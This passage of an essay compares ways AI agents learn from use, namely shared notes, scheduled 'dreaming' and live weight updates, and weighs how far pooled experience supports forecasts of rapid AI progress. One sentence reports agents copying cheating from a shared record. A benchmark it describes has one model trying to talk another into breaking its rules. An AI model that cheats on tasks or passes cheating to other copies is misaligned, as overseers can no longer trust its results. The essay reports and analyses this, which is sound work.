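Even companies that specialise in learning from live use work in batches. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the start-up Trajectory, who called the current stage "pseudo-continual learning", in which data arrives continuously but developers train on it offline and then upload a new model. Malde said that learning immediately from, say, 10,000 live episodes remained an unsolved problem of both engineering and training methods.

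### Shared notes

A faster option is to share what agents learn without changing the weights. An agent writes notes on what it has learned, and other copies read them when they face a similar task. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which many agents can read and write the same files. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for mistakes and methods that recur across agents, then revises the notes. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, though Anthropic does not describe how Harvey tested this.

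*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled test. An agent went through all 97 banking requests from simulated customers four times. After each attempt at a request, it could write a rule for later attempts. All the agents, including those without these rules, could also search about 700 policy documents.

With Mistral Large, a model that companies can run themselves, notes raised the success rate to 1.6 times its level without notes when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when the agent also saw the correct actions after a failure. With Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5, notes with corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral also gained 22 percentage points from Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet gained nearly seven from Mistral's.

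Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the note-keeping system. Their agents also faced the same 97 requests each time, so the main results show how well notes help with recurring problems but are weaker evidence about new ones.

Notes from other users seem to add less than an agent's own notes. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested four models with no notes of past experience, with notes from one user's history, and with notes pooled across users. On web-navigation tasks, notes from one user raised the share of correct steps by 6 to 8.5 percentage points, and pooling added another 2.4 to 4.1. On two other benchmarks, pooling added 0.2 to 2.9 points.

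Pooling helped most when a user had little relevant experience, which suggests that the benefit shrinks as each agent builds up its own experience. But one model's score on a coding test fell from 56 to 50 when the agents could see other users' preferences as well as their methods, probably because what suited one user was wrong for another.

Good notes are still far from enough for many jobs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and agents must pass each level to reach the next. Agents keep their notes throughout, but their weights never change. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. Across the systems, feedback and a second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, which includes the benefit of having another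 try.

Notes spread quickly partly because they don't have to go through the tests that new weights must pass. Tablan and colleagues list a fresh safety evaluation among the drawbacks of every weight update. But a bad note can also spread quickly, as Vaid found when agents copied cheating from a shared record. Anthropic logs every change so that developers can restore an earlier version. It also lets them review the results of dreaming before agents use them, though this review brings back some of the delay.

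### Live weight updates

A weight update changes what a copy does without requiring it to find and read the right note. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) compared live updates with the simpler method of showing the model examples from earlier episodes. A small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had to follow a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as the defending model improved.

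The model worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. As in live use, it could attempt each scenario only once while collecting data, which excludes methods that compare several responses to the same problem. The table shows how often the model followed the rules.

| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Examples of past episodes | 28.3% | 24.1% |
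| Weight updates, standard method (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

Self-distillation works much like Cursor's hints, in that feedback on an attempt helps the model act as its own teacher. It also caused about half as much forgetting of earlier scenarios as the examples did. All the weight-update methods reused stored episodes many times. With one method, reusing each episode for up to 25 updates helped, but reusing it for 50 made training unstable.

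The result supports weight updates over raw examples, but Fallah and colleagues did not compare weight updates with carefully written notes. They tested one small model on one kind of task. Malde reported that self-distillation became unstable in a model with 120 billion parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls, because repeated corrections trained it to hesitate and reconsider. He said adjusting the strength of the correction at each step had helped, but gave no scores.

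The system is also fast partly because it loads new weights into the live model as training proceeds, without a round of release tests like Cursor's. A product with millions of users would need to add those tests.

### Time saved after the outcome, not before

The choice of method matters a great deal when outcomes arrive quickly but very little when they arrive slowly. For example, a note might reach other copies in a minute, a live weight update might take four hours, and a lesson might take 90 days to reach users through the next model.

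| Method | Total time if the outcome takes an hour | Total time if the outcome takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared note | 1 hour | 90 days |
| Live weight update | 5 hours | 90 days and 4 hours |
| Next model | 90 days | 180 days |

Switching from weight updates to notes would let a coding assistant whose users respond within an hour learn from their feedback in a fifth of the time. The same switch would save the subscription business four hours out of 90 days. Not waiting for the next model would halve the business's total time, but after that it could learn faster only by finding out sooner which customers stay.

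## What this implies for forecasts of fast AI progress

Once a lesson can reach every copy within hours, the main limit on learning tasks with slow feedback is the wait for outcomes. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress nevertheless rely on learning from use. They are based on the idea that a system whose copies worked in every occupation and shared what they learned would soon have more experience than any person or company.

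### The case for pooled experience

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that language models don't get better at a job with practice the way employees do. A model may pick up a writer's taste after a few corrected paragraphs, but it loses this when the session ends. Patel compares rewriting a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

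Patel expects the situation to reverse once models can learn on the job, because copies can merge what they have learned and people can't. One AI would then be learning every job in the world. Patel wrote that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without any further progress in algorithms. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

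In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds a mechanism suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes how such learning might work by the end of 2027. An agent works alongside a user for a week, and the user then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training moves what the agent learned into the shared weights. Patel expects such experience to overtake training before release as the main source of improvement.

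By November 2026, Patel expected faster progress than he had before, because he now thought AI would automate AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Less than a year earlier, Patel had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover how to learn from experience. The speed of AI's advances in mathematics did much to change his mind.

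The 2025 argument has four premises: copies learn from their work, their lessons merge, the lessons help in other jobs, and outcomes arrive soon enough for the copies to learn from them. The new forecast doesn't depend on millions of deployed copies pooling their experience, so evidence against the 2025 argument doesn't refute the new forecast.

### Whether copies learn and their lessons merge

Copies already learn within a session from the text in front of them, which takes few examples but a lot of memory. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token it reads in a session, while training stored only about 0.075 bits per token in its weights, a 35-million-fold difference. Moving lessons into the weights saves that memory, but weight updates need far more examples. Cursor's Tab model could learn from live use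 partly because it was learning the same thing from all its users, namely which edits people accept.

Patel's preferred remedy is self-distillation, which trains the model without a session's context to imitate the same model with it. This needs no final reward, so it can be done before results arrive, but it can pass on only what the model worked out during the session. If an agent plans a sales campaign in March and customers decide in June whether to buy, self-distillation in March spreads the agent's opinion of its plan to every copy. A thumbs up at the end of the week has the same weakness, because it records what the user thought of the plan.

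Pooling transcripts doesn't solve the problem of slow feedback. A model already predicts its own output as well as possible, so training it on unfiltered samples of that output gives an expected gradient of zero. New information has to come from outside, such as a customer's reply, an error message or confirmation that an attempt succeeded. Copies can pool replies and error messages immediately, but for many jobs, confirmation of success comes months later.

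Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks models and people differ in degree at learning on the job. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both.

Merging what the copies learn is mechanically easy because they share weights, but each extra copy contributes less. Patel suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. A very large fleet is most useful for learning about rare problems. If a problem comes up in one job out of 10,000, a thousand copies doing one job each have about a 10% chance of meeting it, while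 a million copies would meet it about 100 times.

Some lessons shouldn't be pooled, because what staff learn about one firm's software, customers and internal politics may be wrong for another firm. Similarly, notes on other users' preferences lowered one model's coding score. Patel noted in June 2026 that live weight updates had taught models the same thing across many users, but had not yet taught them different things for different users.

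### Whether lessons transfer and arrive in time

If lessons from one job didn't help with another, a system deployed everywhere would be a collection of specialists. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said she spent her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel objects that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and has other small tasks, and that a human worker doesn't need a new training programme for each.

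Patel has since given two examples of wide transfer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. He adds that developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and these models proved useful elsewhere too. Both are mainly examples of a learning method transferring. The 2025 argument depends on the lessons themselves transferring, so that selling insurance makes a copy better at running a warehouse. The experiments covered earlier, with robots, shared notes and live updates, didn't test this.

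Patel himself makes the strongest case against the last premise, that outcomes arrive in time. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls a task "grindable" if many copies can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that resets exactly. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website is easy, yet progress on such tasks has been slower than in coding. One reason Patel gives is that Amazon would block a thousand agents from practising on its real checkout page, so developers have to build a copy of the site first.

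Nobody can build such a copy for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events thousands of times with one action changed to see what made the difference. More AI copies could run more campaigns, but each campaign would have a different candidate and different voters.

Patel's speculative answer is "dreaming", in which a model builds its own simulation of the work and practises in it. The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An Atari game's fixed rules show up within minutes of play, but a market's response to a new product may not show up for months, and until then any simulation of it is guesswork.

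AI copies also have little experience of whole jobs to pool yet. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel as saying in early December that AI had not yet automated white-collar jobs end to end and would probably start to in a year or two.

### The argument that skill needs contact with the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would improve more on its tests than at the work the tests stand for.

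The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems get good at what they practise. By Reed's account, models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam still lost at noughts and crosses.
2. AI companies lack the data for practising most jobs. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Learning less wastefully doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.
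3. Simulation can't supply the data, because an AI can't check its progress at a skill without access to real results. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.
4. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by choosing, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy before the product went on sale.

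Reed concludes that superintelligence will require "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". The steps in Reed's argument support the need for real interaction better than the need for it to be serial. Ten thousand copies of an AI can sell to ten thousand customers at once, and each sale reveals a preference that no simulator could supply. Deployment is slow only if outcomes take a long time to appear or if each trial depends on the one before it.

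A footnote in Reed comes closer to an argument for serial time. Each deployment of AI may change which tasks the economy needs next, so data from before the change wouldn't show how to do the new tasks. The same would be true of businesses responding to each other's moves, because no number of copies can collect data on a competitor's response before it happens.

Reed largely agrees with Patel's 2025 view on the value of deployment, and cites Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" as a version of his own view. In both views, AI learns most jobs by doing them. In Patel's November 2026 position, by contrast, a research system gets much better at learning before it is deployed.

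Patel replies to such objections that general progress shows up on many fast measures. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* lists how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without trying it on a varied set of real problems. A video game tests learning from few examples, but it gives a score within minutes, so a system could do well on it and still be poor at working out which of last year's decisions caused this year's loss.

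### Why people don't need a million companies

Skill at a whole task can come partly from practising its parts. Chief executives learn to run a company after a handful of attempts, and many manage on their first, because they already know how to negotiate, hire, read accounts and judge people. An AI that had practised the same component skills in tasks with quick feedback might likewise need few slow trials. The hundred-stage treatment course is an extreme case, in which raising the chance of a right choice from 10% to 50% saved more rounds than using ten thousand times as many copies.

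Executives learn to judge which skill a situation calls for and which of five urgent problems to leave alone, and much of the feedback on those judgments is slow. People also take a long time to train. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and that in many jobs new employees don't pay for themselves for years. An AI developer would need to do the equivalent training only once, and every later copy would start from the result.

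Extra copies could help distinguish skill from luck, which human executives can't reliably do. A single company's success may be due more to timing than strategy. An operator with copies running 100 companies could compare strategies across them, but would wait as long for results as with one company and need the money to run all 100.

### Coordinating many workers and waiting for the world

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) questions the usual assumption in forecasts of automated research that more AI researchers always mean faster progress. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers may make the same discovery twice, which is no more useful than making it once.

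The usual growth models allow for some duplication but still let progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell adds a ceiling. In symbols,

effective research input = min(R, P)

where R is the amount of research labour and equipment and P is the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully employ only 10,000 at once, another million adds nothing until P rises. Raising P takes research too.

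Suppose AI research is fully automated and the usual model predicts explosive growth. The outcome then depends on how fast P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as R, the explosion happens as the usual model predicts.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

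Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. He expects a big one-off rise in P when AI replaces human researchers, because copies can share code, records and context without years of training. He still thinks automating research would probably cause a technological explosion. The model leaves out other ways AI could speed up research, such as each researcher becoming more capable.

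Trammell's ceiling reflects two limits that need different remedies. The first is coordination, since copies may duplicate work, miss one another's results or share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that even a hundred physicists who all thought like Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. The second is what he calls serial depth, the time experiments take because some steps must wait for earlier ones.

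Slow feedback and poor coordination are easy to confuse because both make extra workers less useful, but better coordination fixes only the second. If the subscription business coordinated its 10,000 copies perfectly, it would still have to wait 90 days to see which customers stayed. When copies search for a proof, a computer can check each attempt immediately, but the copies may all try the same idea, so dividing the work better would speed up the search.

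Faster chips shorten a training run, and more chips often do too, up to the limit that Amdahl's law sets. But neither shortens the wait for events in the world, such as a patient's recovery or a customer's decision.

### What AI researchers expected from 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labour, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

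| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

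Even in the highest estimate, 900 times the labour produces only a 20-fold speed-up. Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

The researchers also disagreed about how much a project would gain from better management of experiments. One thought that allocating staff and chips well would speed up a project by 5%, while another thought it would make the project 10 to 100 times faster. One doubted that adding researchers would increase the number of projects proportionately, because they might have to review each other's code. The interviewees otherwise treated coordination limits like this one as secondary.

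"Running time" in these answers includes both the wait for chips and the time an experiment takes to run. A company can clear the backlog one researcher described by buying more chips. Shortening a single large experiment is harder, and small experiments can't always replace it because some methods work only at large scale. Another researcher said that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need real-world data, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the available thinking. That researcher would use the extra thinking to build laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

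Five people from the interviewers' networks aren't a representative sample of the field, and Forethought warns that the five probably expect faster progress than most. They also answered before coding agents became common. Evidence from 2026 falls within their range, though it comes from a company that had automated only part of its research. According to Patel, the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

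### Five kinds of work compared

Extra copies help some kinds of work much more than others, so a single forecast for "AI progress" can mislead. The table gives a documented duration for each kind of work. The figure for mathematics is the time AI took to solve a whole problem, while the others are mainly the time spent waiting for a single outcome.

| Work | Documented duration | What has to happen in sequence | What more copies can do |
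|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Later steps of a proof build on earlier ones | Try many approaches at once |
| Software | Within an hour for most users' reactions to Cursor's agent, about five hours for a full round | Fixes depend on faults that users find | Fill larger batches and test more versions |
| Sales and subscriptions | 60 days of listening at Spotify, two months for Netflix's longer tests | A new offer may depend on how customers took the last one | Compare more offers in the same period |
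| Drug trials | About six months per patient in the HIV trial TAILoR, after 29 months of recruitment | Later trials depend on the results of earlier ones | Design trials and analyse results, but not supply patients |
| Company strategy | Months or years, according to Patel | Each move depends on how rivals and customers responded | Plan more options, and run more companies if there is money for them |

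Patel cites the 88-hour figure as an example of what AI can do when a problem is well defined and the answer is checkable. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Feedback is slow in this part of mathematics, because mathematicians may need years to judge whether a new field is fruitful and can't use a proof checker to do it.

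In drug trials and company strategy, AI copies don't even raise throughput by themselves. Extra copies can answer more complaints, but they don't supply more patients for a trial. TAILoR's organisers might have recruited patients faster by running the trial at more hospitals, but that takes doctors and money.

Reed cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting AI to make 50 to 100 years of biological progress possible in a decade. For that to happen, the longest chain of experiments that each depend on the one before would have to fit into ten years. It might fit if biology has been slow mainly because of too few scientists, too little money and too many avoidable failures, but not if each important discovery needs a long human trial that nobody can design until the previous trial ends. More AI biologists might find better early signals of whether a drug works, which would shorten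 the chain, but checking those signals requires waiting for the later outcomes they are meant to predict.

In speed of feedback, AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine. A small training experiment may produce results within hours, and AI companies control the computers it runs on. A large run can take months, as OpenAI's Dota 2 run did. Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because companies care whether a method works and much less about why. This is a good reason to expect research on learning algorithms to speed up before fields with slow feedback. How much those fields would then gain depends on whether better algorithms can learn from fewer slow trials.

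### How far informed opinion is divided

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November discussion between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how likely fast AI progress is. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

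Kokotajlo explained part of this view in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, which *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He reasoned that once AI writes code better than any person, research on algorithms will speed up so much that advances otherwise due in 2032 will arrive within the same year. Because this research is about how to learn, slow feedback in other fields needn't delay it, though such feedback would affect what the resulting system could learn afterwards.

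Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier but not to change the nature of the models dramatically.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed put more weight on experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they think a system has to keep learning from what happens to it because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", so they disagree with people who hope models could practise mainly in worlds they create themselves.

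Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI by 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The results of both tasks are visible within minutes or hours.
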